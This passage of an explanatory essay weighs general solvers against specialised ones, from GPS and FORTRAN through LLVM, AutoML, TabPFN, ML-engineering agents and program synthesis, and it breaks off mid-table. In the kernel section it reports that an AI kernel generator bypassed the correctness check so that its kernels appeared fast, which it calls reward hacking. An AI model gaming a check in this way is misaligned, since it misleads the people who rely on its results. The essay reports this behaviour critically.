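Their method, *means-ends analysis*, compares the current situation with the goal, picks out an important difference, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, and the method starts again on that goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start because the battery is flat, so the parent needs a new battery, which a repair shop can supply, and a telephone to call the shop.

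GPS proved theorems in symbolic logic and solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had described its work on eleven kinds of task, including simple integrals and the parsing of sentences. The same core program handled all of them. But for each task, people had to specify the possible situations, the actions, the differences that mattered and the actions that reduced each difference, so they did much of the hard thinking before the program started. On larger problems the number of possible sequences of actions grew too fast, and GPS had no knowledge of the subject it could use to choose which ones to pursue.

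Expert systems started from that knowledge. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others began at Stanford in 1965, used chemists' rules to work out molecular structures from mass-spectrometer readings. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred rules from physicians to choose antibiotics for serious infections. Its method of reasoning was simple, and the rules gave it nearly all of its ability, which GPS could not match. In a blinded 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's choices for meningitis acceptable, while the five Stanford faculty members in the comparison scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

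Expert systems later ran into the limits that Sutton describes, because people had to write and maintain every rule. But general methods took decades to overtake them, and those methods were of a different kind from GPS, so anyone who needed a medical program in the 1970s was right not to wait.

### What software engineers charge for generality

Programmers make this choice all the time, and many of them distrust early generality. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, estimated its cost in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), using rules of thumb rather than measurements. By his estimate, turning a program that works for its author into a product that anyone can run, repair and extend, on many kinds of data, costs at least three times as much as the original program. Making it work as a component of a larger system also triples the cost, so a program that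 does both costs nine times as much.

Using Brooks's figures, B is 3s for a general product, where s is the effort of writing a program for one job. If adapting and checking the product takes a quarter of s each time, the break-even number is 3/(1 − 1/4), or 4 jobs. For the version that takes nine times the effort, it is 12 jobs. A programmer who has one job and a hunch that others will follow is likely to spend more effort on generalising than it saves.

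The *rule of three*, which Martin Fowler popularised in *Refactoring* (1999) and credited to Don Roberts, is similar advice. The programmer writes code for the first case, tolerates duplication in the second, and generalises at the third. Robert Glass's related rule for shared libraries is to try a component in three different applications before accepting it as reusable.

Another reason to wait is that a programmer with only one case has to guess which of its features later cases will share, and a wrong guess is hard to undo. Other people's code comes to depend on the shared routine, and each case that doesn't quite fit adds another option or exception, until the routine is harder to understand than separate copies would have been. The programmer Sandi Metz advises that "duplication is far cheaper than the wrong abstraction." Solving the first two cases directly shows programmers what those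 cases share, which gives them some of the vision that Pólya required of an ambitious plan.

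## Compilers: does repeated use repay the cost of generality?

A computer's processor carries out only very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program, and each type of processor has its own set. A *compiler* is a program that translates a more readable programming language into those instructions. Writing the instructions for one program by hand solves a single instance of the problem, while a compiler solves it for every program written in its language. Compilers are among the oldest general solvers in wide use. The builders of an early one, IBM's FORTRAN compiler, recorded its costs and savings.

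### What slow code would have cost

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote machine code or assembly language, which is machine code with short names in place of numbers. Systems for "automatic programming" existed, but Backus (1981), who led the FORTRAN project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that they slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Most programmers had concluded that no machine could write efficient code.

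Backus proposed the project to IBM in late 1953, largely on grounds of cost. A computing centre spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If programmers and computer each cost 50 out of a total of 100, programming and debugging can cost as much as 75, leaving 25 for running the finished programs. The table shows how much the total cost depends on the speed of the compiled code if a compiler cuts the 75 to a quarter of that amount.

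| Method | Programming and debugging | Running finished programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Compiler, code equally fast | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| Compiler, code half as fast | 19 | 50 | 69 |
| Compiler, code a fifth as fast | 19 | 125 | 144 |

On these assumptions, code that ran at half speed would still save money. But if a program runs so often that running it accounts for 60 of the 100, half-speed code raises the total to 130. The main customers for IBM's new computer, the 704, were aerospace firms with big calculations, and Backus thought they might reject a compiler whose code ran at half speed. The 704 also made the problem harder, because slow arithmetic had masked the inefficiency of earlier systems and the 704 did that arithmetic about ten times faster.

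### How FORTRAN matched hand-written code

The team therefore spent little time on the language and most of it on making the output fast. For example, if each column of a table A holds K numbers, a simple compiler multiplies K by J every time it looks up the entry in row I and column J. A person writing the code by hand notices that the program is stepping through the table in order, and adds a constant to the previous address instead. The FORTRAN compiler had to detect when that shortcut was safe.

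The number of cases to analyse grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the team limited tables to three dimensions. It also gave up tracking every way I and J might change and used the shortcut only in loops written with FORTRAN's DO statement, so FORTRAN produced its best code for only some of the programs it accepted. Years later, Backus and Heising (1964) wrote in *FORTRAN* that the compiled programs usually compared well with hand-coded ones, but they still attached the condition about DO loops.

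The 704 also had only three index registers, which are fast storage for addresses. Two of the programmers found it too hard to produce good loops while allocating only three registers. Backus suggested that they write code for an imaginary 704 with as many index registers as they liked. Later parts of the compiler would simulate the program to estimate how often each piece ran, then fit it into three registers. This was an engineering example of Pólya's inventor's paradox, except that the team had to bring back the three-register limit afterwards.

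In late 1954 the team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and it kept to that estimate until the release in April 1957. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) put the work at two and a half years and 18 person-years in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*. Alan Perlis, whose group had built a simpler compiler called IT, used to joke in talks that FORTRAN had taken 25 person-years while one graduate student had written an IT compiler in a summer. Backus answers in *Transcript of Presentation* that Perlis had overlooked optimisation, which IT did not attempt. Translation alone took little work, and most of the effort went into making the compiled code fast enough for people to use.

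### The break-even number for FORTRAN

The 1957 paper describes a programmer who took a one-day course, wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and had the 704 compile them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong results, which the programmer traced to a single statement. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging, and would not have produced an appreciably faster program. Backus and colleagues warn that a single job chosen by a system's developers is seldom a good measure of the system.

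Better figures came from users. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, kept careful records of many jobs done with FORTRAN and many done by hand. Backus (1958) reports in *Automatic Programming* that the company's cost per debugged instruction with FORTRAN was about a quarter of the cost by hand, and that users found the programs ran at about the same speed. Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, reports that FORTRAN cut programming effort at General Motors by a factor of between 5 and 10, and the overall cost of a typical programming job, including computer time, by a factor of 2½.

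Eighteen person-years is 216 person-months. If a typical program takes two months and 20 days to write and debug by hand, and FORTRAN cuts this to a quarter, each program saves 2 months, including checking. The break-even number is then 216/2, or 108 programs. By 1958 about 60 sites could run FORTRAN, so each needed to write only two programs for the project to break even. With Perlis's figure of 25 person-years, the break-even number rises to 150.

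The result is sensitive to the size of the programs. The job in the 1957 paper saved about 20 working hours, if debugging is left out. If every job were that small, FORTRAN would break even only after about 1,700 programs, or 29 per site. That still isn't many for a computing centre over a few years. (None of these figures includes the months that the authors spent after the release correcting errors that users reported.)

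The number of programs is fixed in the formula, but FORTRAN increased it. People who had never programmed learned to do so, and Ryckman estimates that the computing workload at General Motors grew at least three times as fast as it would have without FORTRAN. Programs also became larger and more complex, until nobody could say how much work it would have taken to write them by hand. Within 18 months of its release, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the 704s that had it.

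One later attempt at more generality went badly. FORTRAN II compiled slowly because it optimised code even when a programmer only wanted to test a change. Backus urged IBM to offer a second, fast compiler for debugging. FORTRAN IV's developers instead tried to do both jobs with one compiler, but it compiled more slowly than later fast compilers and produced worse code than FORTRAN II.

### A shared layer for all languages and machines

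The FORTRAN team had not expected other computers to use nearly the same language. By 1958 there were several languages and many incompatible machines, and each pairing of language and machine needed its own compiler. A committee of SHARE, the association of IBM users, proposed a universal intermediate language called UNCOL. This would require one translator into UNCOL for each programming language and one out of it for each machine.

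With M languages and N machines, direct translation takes M × N translators, while a shared layer takes M + N. For 5 languages and 8 machines, that is 40 translators against 13. With 2 languages and 2 machines, both approaches need 4, and with a single language the shared layer needs one more than direct translation. So the shared layer saves work only when there are enough languages and machines, and only if translating in two steps produces code as good as a direct compiler's.

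Melvin Conway soon published a design in *Proposal for an UNCOL*. Its middle language has just two instructions, one that moves a value and one that carries out a named operation. To compute B × C + D, a program moves B and C to standard places, executes "multiply", moves the result and D to the same places, and executes "add". Conway had found that simpler middle languages were easier to turn into compact machine code, which suggested that universality and efficiency went together. But both halves of the compiler still had to use the same list of operations, and Conway conceded that the design's suitability for all computation was "open to question".

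HOPL's *UNCOL*, an entry in an online history of programming languages, describes UNCOL as "much discussed but never implemented". Shape of Code (2014), a software-engineering blog, explains a difficulty with any such shared layer. Good machine code depends on knowing as much as possible about the original program, so the layer has to come early, before translation discards information. If it comes later, it picks up assumptions about one machine that cause trouble on machines that work differently.

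In the 2000s a shared layer did succeed on a large scale. LLVM, which Chris Lattner and Vikram Adve began at the University of Illinois in 2000, has a middle language for an idealised machine with unlimited registers, much like the imaginary 704. Compilers for C, C++, Rust, Swift and Julia translate into it, and LLVM optimises the result and produces code for most common processors. This saves more work than M + N suggests, because the optimiser takes the most work to build and all of these languages share it.

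Processors had become more alike since 1958. The IBM 704 worked with 36 binary digits at a time and the IBM 650 with ten decimal ones, but by 2000 nearly all processors used 8-bit bytes and the same standard for fractional numbers. Compiler technology had also improved. LLVM's middle language, for example, gives each variable a value only once, which makes it easy to trace where every value came from. Researchers at IBM worked out how to use that form efficiently in the 1980s. PLDB, a database of programming languages, quotes Macrakis's 1993 view that UNCOL failed because languages and compilers "were not yet mature".

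LLVM also has a more modest goal than UNCOL had. Its developers warn that C programs in the middle language are not portable between machines, because details such as the sizes of numbers are already fixed by that stage. The creators of Rust and Swift each added a middle language of their own above LLVM's, to use facts about the program that LLVM's version loses. Narrower shared layers had worked before LLVM. A post on the ClassicCmp mailing list (2026) describes ICODE, which by the late 1980s connected five languages to about 20 kinds of machine with roughly 25 translators instead of 100. UNCOL's idea was sound, but it was meant to cover a wider range of languages and machines than people knew how to handle in 1958.

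### Where specialised code still wins

A *numerical kernel* is a short routine that does one heavy calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices). In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer. A simple C program took 543 seconds. They then rewrote it to use all the cores, work on blocks that fit in fast memory, and use the processor's special instructions for handling several numbers at once. The rewritten program took 0.41 seconds, which is about 1,300 times faster.

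A compiler has to finish quickly and preserve the meaning of every program, so it makes only changes it can show to be safe. An expert working on one kernel knows what the calculation is for and can reorganise all of it. Tri Dao and colleagues did this in 2022 with FlashAttention, a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models. The standard method writes a large table of intermediate results to memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks and corrects its running totals as it goes, so it never stores the whole table. Designing it required some algebra as well as knowledge of the chip.

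Hand-tuning a kernel may need repeating for each new chip. The second version of FlashAttention used only 35% of the capacity of Nvidia's H100, and in 2024 its developers had to write a third version to reach 75%. But a kernel can run so often that a small gain pays for a lot of labour. Suppose a kernel takes up a tenth of the time of 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Making it 20% faster frees about 167 chips, worth $2.9 million a year. Repeated use can therefore repay the cost of tuning one kernel by hand, as well as the cost of a compiler that serves many programs.

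Programmers have tried to automate this tuning since the 1990s, when a system called ATLAS generated many versions of a routine, timed them on the user's machine and kept the fastest. Kazushige Goto's hand-written assembly was still faster on many processors. Language models have since made the search much broader. On KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Stanford researchers released in early 2025, the best models wrote correct kernels that ran faster than the standard software for fewer than 20% of the tasks. Models have since become much better at programming, so that figure is out of date. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system that uses language models to propose and test changes to code, had made a matrix kernel 23% faster. The kernel is used to train DeepMind's Gemini models, and the change cut their total training time by 1%.

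Timing a kernel is easy, but a generator can exploit any gap in the test. Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that its system had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the usual ones. Outsiders then found that some were fast only because the system had bypassed the check for correct answers. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. When the checks work, the generator is a general solver, although each kernel it writes is as specialised as a hand-written one.

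### Exact specifications and cheap tests

Compilers are well suited to a general solution partly because people can define a correct result exactly. A language's rules define what each program should do, with some deliberate gaps, and the compiled program must do it. To test a compiler, a developer can compile a program, run it and compare the output with the expected output. If nobody knows the expected output, the developer can compile the program with two compilers and run both versions. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, provided the program avoids the gaps in the rules.

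In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported on three years of this kind of testing. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. It found more than 325 previously unknown errors. Every compiler they tested, including ones that millions of people relied on, sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One partial exception was CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved mathematically that its main stages preserve the meaning of every program. Such a proof is possible only because the specification is exact. After about six years of computing time, Csmith had found no wrong code from CompCert's latest version.

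Widespread use also helps with checking, an advantage that a method used only once doesn't have. After FORTRAN's release, customers all over the country reported errors by telegram, letter and telephone, and the team sent corrections to every site.

### A C compiler written by AI agents

These conditions also make compilers a good project for AI agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment, specified a few features of the design and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access. With no agent in charge, each one repeatedly chose a task, claimed it by writing a small file that the others could see, and merged its changes into the shared code.

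The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC, the standard free compiler, does with all optimisations off. For one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, its output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Its assembler and linker, which turn the output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. It could not compile some programs, and by the end new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to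 fix several of these faults, without full success, and concluded that the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

The agents depended heavily on tests that people had already written. Carlini worked mostly on the testing environment, because agents with an imperfect test "will solve the wrong problem". Test suites with hundreds of separate cases also made the work easy to divide, since each agent could take a different failure. Compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same error, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler only the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down further. This split one big test into many small ones, but it required a C compiler that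 already worked.

The $20,000 can't be fairly compared with FORTRAN's 18 person-years, because the FORTRAN team had no reference compiler and had to invent its optimisation methods, and optimisation is where the agents' compiler is weakest. The $20,000 also leaves out Carlini's time, the model, the test suites and GCC. Carlini built the compiler to find out what the model could do, and it has no break-even number because anyone can already use GCC for free and get faster code.

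Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code later that month and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). Lattner thought that AI now automates the implementation of software, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important. Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves, since it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

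## Automated machine learning: can a search find what experts design by hand?

Unlike a C compiler, which follows a written standard, a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs has to use rules that nobody can write down. People use machine learning for such tasks because a model can learn the rules from examples. Someone still has to choose the kind of model, its size and its training settings, and experts usually do this by trial and error. *Automated machine learning*, or AutoML, aims to replace that work with a procedure that takes any dataset and returns a good model. Each dataset is an instance, and the problem family is all the datasets people want to learn from. This family is far narrower than the set of all possible problems in the no-free-lunch theorems.

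Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide such a procedure into three parts. The *search space* is the set of models it may consider, and the *search method* decides which of them to try next. The *evaluation method* estimates how good each model is, normally by training it and counting its errors on data held back from training. The developers of established systems such as Auto-sklearn and AutoGluon define the search space in advance (*1GC-7RC*, 2026), so they decide which models the automatic search can find.

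### Searching for network designs

The most ambitious early projects searched for the *architecture* of a neural network, meaning its layers and the connections between them. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to design others. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters from four options each, and chose which earlier layers to connect to it. The system then trained each network on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten kinds of object, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 more. Reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to accurate networks.

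Three choices with four options each give 64 possibilities per layer, so a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ possible designs, even before the controller chooses connections. The controller tried 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics chips (GPUs) at once. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), puts the running time at three to four weeks, or around 50 years for one GPU. The best network misclassified 3.65% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier human design of a similar kind, a difference of nine images. Another hand-designed network in Zoph and Le's table did better than both, with an error of 3.46%.

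Most of the computing time went into training candidates from scratch and then discarding them. *Weight-sharing* methods, such as ENAS and DARTS, instead train one large network that contains every candidate, and they test a candidate by using only its parts of that network. The search then takes about as much computation as training a single network, but the estimates of each candidate's quality are rougher.

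### Random search in the same space

Li and Talwalkar tested how much the search methods improved on random choice. They picked architectures at random and stopped training the worst ones early. Their best network had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS did better, but random choice with weight-sharing roughly matched DARTS. They also checked 12 recent conference papers that introduced new search methods, and none included everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

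*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared the networks found by eight search methods with networks drawn at random from each method's own search space. It used five image datasets and trained both groups the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the random networks were more accurate on average. Only one method beat random choice on all five datasets, and the largest gain by any method on any dataset was under 3%.

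Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random networks from the search space that DARTS uses. The worst classified 96.18% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly and the best 97.56%, so even a perfect search could have gained little over a random pick. People fixed that space's overall layout in advance, as a stack of repeated blocks called cells, and the search only fills in the operations inside a cell. When Yang and colleagues substituted a deliberately poor set of operations, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points. Training methods mattered more. Standard tricks, such as altering the training images and training for longer, raised accuracy by over three points, while the best gain from searching on CIFAR-10 was 0.69.

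The people who designed the search space had therefore solved most of the problem before the search began, by excluding nearly all bad networks, much as people did the hard thinking for the General Problem Solver. The field also fits poorly with Sutton's bitter lesson, because these projects used a lot of computation for search, yet most of the improvement came from human knowledge. But Yang and colleagues tested only fast methods in narrow spaces. A wider space might contain much better networks, and a random pick from it would also be much worse, so a good search method would make more difference, though it would need to try many more candidates.

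### Training a network to train other networks

Another way to automate the expert's work is to learn part of the training process. An *optimiser* is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. At each step it uses the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, to calculate how far to move each weight. People designed the standard optimisers, such as Adam, and users still have to tune them for each job, especially the step size.

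In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) replaced the rule with a small neural network. Their program generated random training jobs that varied in network type, network size and dataset. It made small random changes to VeLO's weights, used each altered version to train models from start to finish, and compared the final errors. It then shifted VeLO's weights towards the changes that had worked best. Repeating this on thousands of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks took around 4,000 TPU-months.

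On 83 fairly small test jobs, VeLO trained faster than Adam every time, even though Adam used the best of 15 step sizes and VeLO was not tuned. On about half the jobs, it was more than four times faster. On more than 85% of them, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam.

VeLO did much worse on jobs unlike those it had learned from:

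- **Large models.** It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights. Few of its training jobs had used a model even 5% of that size. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and lost to a standard optimiser that nobody had tuned.
- **Long runs.** Its results got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the longest it had trained on.
- **Continued training.** It had always started from random weights, and when it took over a partly trained model the error jumped.
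- **Reinforcement learning.** In one test, VeLO had to train a simulated four-legged creature to walk, and the creature learned only to stand still.

An independent test was less favourable still. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five standard optimisers, left at their default settings, on four larger jobs. VeLO had the lowest training error on only one of the four and was not consistently faster. It also needed tuning after all, because users have to tell it how many steps the run will last, and on some jobs it reached the target error with one number but not with another.

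Rezk and colleagues argue that this undermines the case for the compute spent on training VeLO, which depended on savings across many later jobs. Suppose a user would otherwise run Adam 15 times for an hour each, and VeLO needs a single run of 15 minutes. VeLO then saves 14.75 TPU-hours per job. Its training took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours, so it would break even after roughly 200,000 jobs. If a job instead takes 1,000 chips a month with Adam, a fourfold speed-up saves 750 TPU-months, and VeLO breaks even after six jobs without counting savings on tuning. But VeLO failed on jobs of that size, where it could have saved the most.

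Later attempts have been more modest and have transferred better. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimiser in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels. The optimiser then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a job about a million times larger, and did better than both VeLO and AdamW, the usual version of Adam. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user, which Moudgil and colleagues think is one reason it transfers so well. It also borrows a processing step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser. Celo2 therefore automates less than VeLO was meant to and builds in more human knowledge.

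Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved Celo2 by first training it to imitate a hand-designed optimiser and by training it on the later stages of model training, where learned optimisers tend to fail. The improved optimiser beat Muon on two small language models, but Muon was still best on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Huang and colleagues say most people still use hand-designed optimisers.

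### TabPFN: one model for many tables

AutoML has done better with data in tables, such as spreadsheets. A typical task is to predict one column, such as whether a patient has a disease, from the others. For about 20 years, the best methods were mostly ensembles of decision trees, which people tuned separately for each table. Most tables are small, and the same number can mean a dose in one and a temperature in another, so knowledge from one table is hard to use on the next.

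*TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced a transformer for small tables that learns how to learn from a table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes how a later version works.

1. A program invents a table. It draws a random network of causes and effects, links the variables with random formulas and decision trees, and feeds random noise through the network to produce the rows. It picks some variables as the known columns and one as the column to predict.
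2. The program hides some entries in that last column, and TabPFN predicts them from the rest of the table. Training adjusts TabPFN's weights to reduce its errors over about 100 million invented tables.
3. A user gives the finished model a real table, with known answers in some rows and blanks in others. TabPFN fills in the blanks in one pass, and its weights don't change.

Baxter's guarantee for new tasks required a huge number of training tasks, and here a program can invent them with almost no effort. The result can be good only to the extent that the invented tables resemble real ones, so instead of designing the learning method, experts now design the program that invents its examples.

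The *Nature* paper tested TabPFN on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. On a scale where the best method on each table scores 1 and the worst scores 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 without tuning, while CatBoost, a leading tree method, averaged 0.822 with tuning. CatBoost still won on some tables.

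Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer-grade GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours. If each use saves four hours of tuning, and an hour on one GPU counts the same as an hour on the eight processor cores that did the tuning, training breaks even after about 670 tables, not counting the research that led to the design. VeLO was also trained once for use on many problems, but TabPFN took far less compute to train and works on the tables most people have. On OpenML, a popular site for sharing datasets, 76% of the datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows.

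The limits have also risen quickly, as *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs, shows.

| Version | Released | Maximum rows | Maximum columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | July 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

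The obvious rival to TabPFN from conventional AutoML is AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many models. In November 2025, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported that a tuned version of the model beat AutoGluon run for four hours at predicting numbers and came close at predicting categories. By September 2026, TabPFN-3.5 led AutoGluon's strongest setting by 130 Elo points on TabArena, a public ranking based on 51 datasets, and took a fifth of the time. That lead corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. A slower variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first of 89 methods. By then, AutoGluon had started to include TabPFN among the models it combines, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) notes, so the two approaches are not entirely separate.

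These rankings mostly use tables whose new rows resemble the old ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) assembled 142 datasets that include harder cases, such as predicting for a hospital that supplied none of the training records. Pretrained table models matched or beat the best conventional method on about 70% of the datasets and clearly lost on the other 42, mainly those with more than 100,000 rows or with new rows from a new group. Several of its authors work for Prior Labs, which makes the unfavourable results more convincing. TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first overall on this benchmark too, but tuned conventional neural networks still do better on the largest tables and on predictions for new groups or later dates. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them on those predictions.

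### General agents as machine-learning engineers

All of these systems work within a family that people defined in advance, whereas an AI agent based on a language model can read a description of the task, write any program, run it and try again. *MLE-bench*, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one against the human entrants. In the largest competitions, a bronze requires a place in the top 10%. The best agent in the original paper used OpenAI's o1-preview model and won medals in 16.9% of the competitions.

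In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported that its agent won medals in 54 of the 75 competitions (72%), including 22 golds, and had medals in 35 of them within four hours. A competition counts if any of three runs won a medal, which favors the agent in a comparison with the older average, but that advantage is far too small to explain the improvement. *Praxist* (2026) warns against comparing results from different research groups at all, because the groups run the test under different conditions.

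Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition in which 150 teams had perfect scores, so an agent that scored 0.99996 out of 1 won no medal. In the same experiments, one agent won twice as many gold medals as another but failed much more often to submit a valid answer and had a lower average rank. Kaggle scores entries on hidden answers, which people cannot do for many of the alignment experiments that similar agents now run.

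The systems with the best results rely mainly on general models, but specialising them still helps. *MLExpert* (2026) ran one small model on the 22 easiest competitions with two sets of supporting software. The model won medals in 36.4% of them with Claude Code, a general programming tool, and in 47.0% with software built for machine-learning tasks. The agent in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) first practised on 407 other Kaggle competitions.

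Agents can also do work that the architecture searches left to people. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) points out that conventional AutoML chooses from a fixed set of options, whereas an agent can change the search space by rewriting the training program. An agent can notice that a column contains dates in two formats, or find out why a program crashed. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) calls the older systems rigid by comparison and says they often fail to beat simple methods when data are scarce.

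Once people have fixed the options, though, older methods are hard to beat. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine ways of improving the training of a small language model, giving each 24 hours. When the list of settings to adjust was fixed, conventional search algorithms did better than language models. An agent that could edit the code came closer but still fell short of the best conventional algorithms, which reached a similar result about four times faster. The comparison covered only one task in March 2026, and models have improved since.

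Agents have therefore taken over much of the engineer's wider job, but they haven't made purpose-built AutoML obsolete, and some use it as a tool. According to *iML* (2026), language-model systems such as MLZero often rely on AutoGluon to build the models. A general agent can thus pass a user's table to AutoGluon, which can pass it to TabPFN, with each system solving a narrower problem than the one before.

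## Program synthesis: from narrow languages to general code models

Agents that build machine-learning models do so by writing programs, and a system that could write any program people asked for would be a far more general solver. *Program synthesis* is the attempt to build such a system. A synthesiser takes a *specification*, a description of what a program should do, and produces a program that does it. Unlike a compiler, whose input already sets out the steps, a synthesiser may have to find the steps from a description of the result alone.

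People can write a specification as a logical formula, a handful of examples or a paragraph of English. A formula is exact but hard to write. Examples and English are easier to write, but they allow more programs that match the specification and still do the wrong thing.

### Extracting programs from proofs

Early researchers based program synthesis on logic. The user describes the problem in axioms and claims that a solution exists, and a theorem prover tries to prove the claim. Manna and Waldinger (1992), in *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, explain that the proof must be constructive, meaning that it must show how to compute the right output as well as prove that it exists. The synthesiser then extracts the program from the proof.

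An example from Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, shows how this works. A robot has to move a box from place b to place d, and there are three axioms:

1. In the starting state, the box is at b.
2. If the box is at b, pushing it from b to c puts it at c.
3. If the box is at c, pushing it from c to d puts it at d.

To prove that the box is at d in some state, Green's program, QA3, first assumes that it never is. By axiom 3 the box can then never be at c, and by axiom 2 it can never be at b, which contradicts axiom 1. QA3 records the actions used in each step, so the finished proof also contains the plan to push the box from b to c and then from c to d.

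Programs that make decisions need more axioms. In another of Green's examples, an action takes the robot unpredictably to either b or c. QA3 could prove that the goal was reachable, but its answer was only that one of two sequences would work. Green had to add axioms for a test and a conditional instruction before QA3 could produce a program that checks where the robot is and acts accordingly. Programs with loops are harder still because reasoning about them requires induction, which sometimes works only for a stronger claim than the one the user wants to prove.

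In principle this approach covers any program whose purpose people can state in logic, but Green reports that representing a problem in formal logic was one of the first difficulties users met. To specify sorting, for example, the user has to say both that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the same items as the input, because otherwise an empty list would qualify. If the robot's room has a second box, the user has to add that pushing one box leaves the other where it was.

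The other obstacle was the search. A prover can combine its statements in many ways, and each new statement adds more combinations. With 20 possible next steps at every point, there are 8,000 sequences of three steps and about 10 trillion sequences of ten. A proof that contains a useful program usually takes many more than ten steps.

### FlashFill: a small language for spreadsheet text

Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research avoided both obstacles by choosing a much narrower family of problems. People on Excel help forums often asked how to rearrange text, for example to split up names or reformat telephone numbers, and they usually gave examples of what they wanted. An expert would reply with a program, the user would find a row where it failed, and the exchange could go on for days. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a synthesiser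 that takes the expert's place.

The synthesiser writes programs in a small language made for these tasks. Each program builds its output by joining pieces of text, which are either fixed or copied from the input. It can specify where a copy starts and ends by counting characters or by using a pattern, such as "just before the second number". The language also has simple loops and conditions. Gulwani left out some common features of text patterns, including a general "or", because they would have prevented the synthesiser from listing all the matching patterns efficiently.

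Suppose a user wants the middle three digits of each telephone number. The table shows four of the programs that fit the first example, and what each one outputs for two more examples.

| Program | 425-706-7709 | (425)-706-7709 | 510.220.5586 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Output the user wants* | *706* | *706* | *220* |
| Always print 706 | 706 | 706 | 706 |
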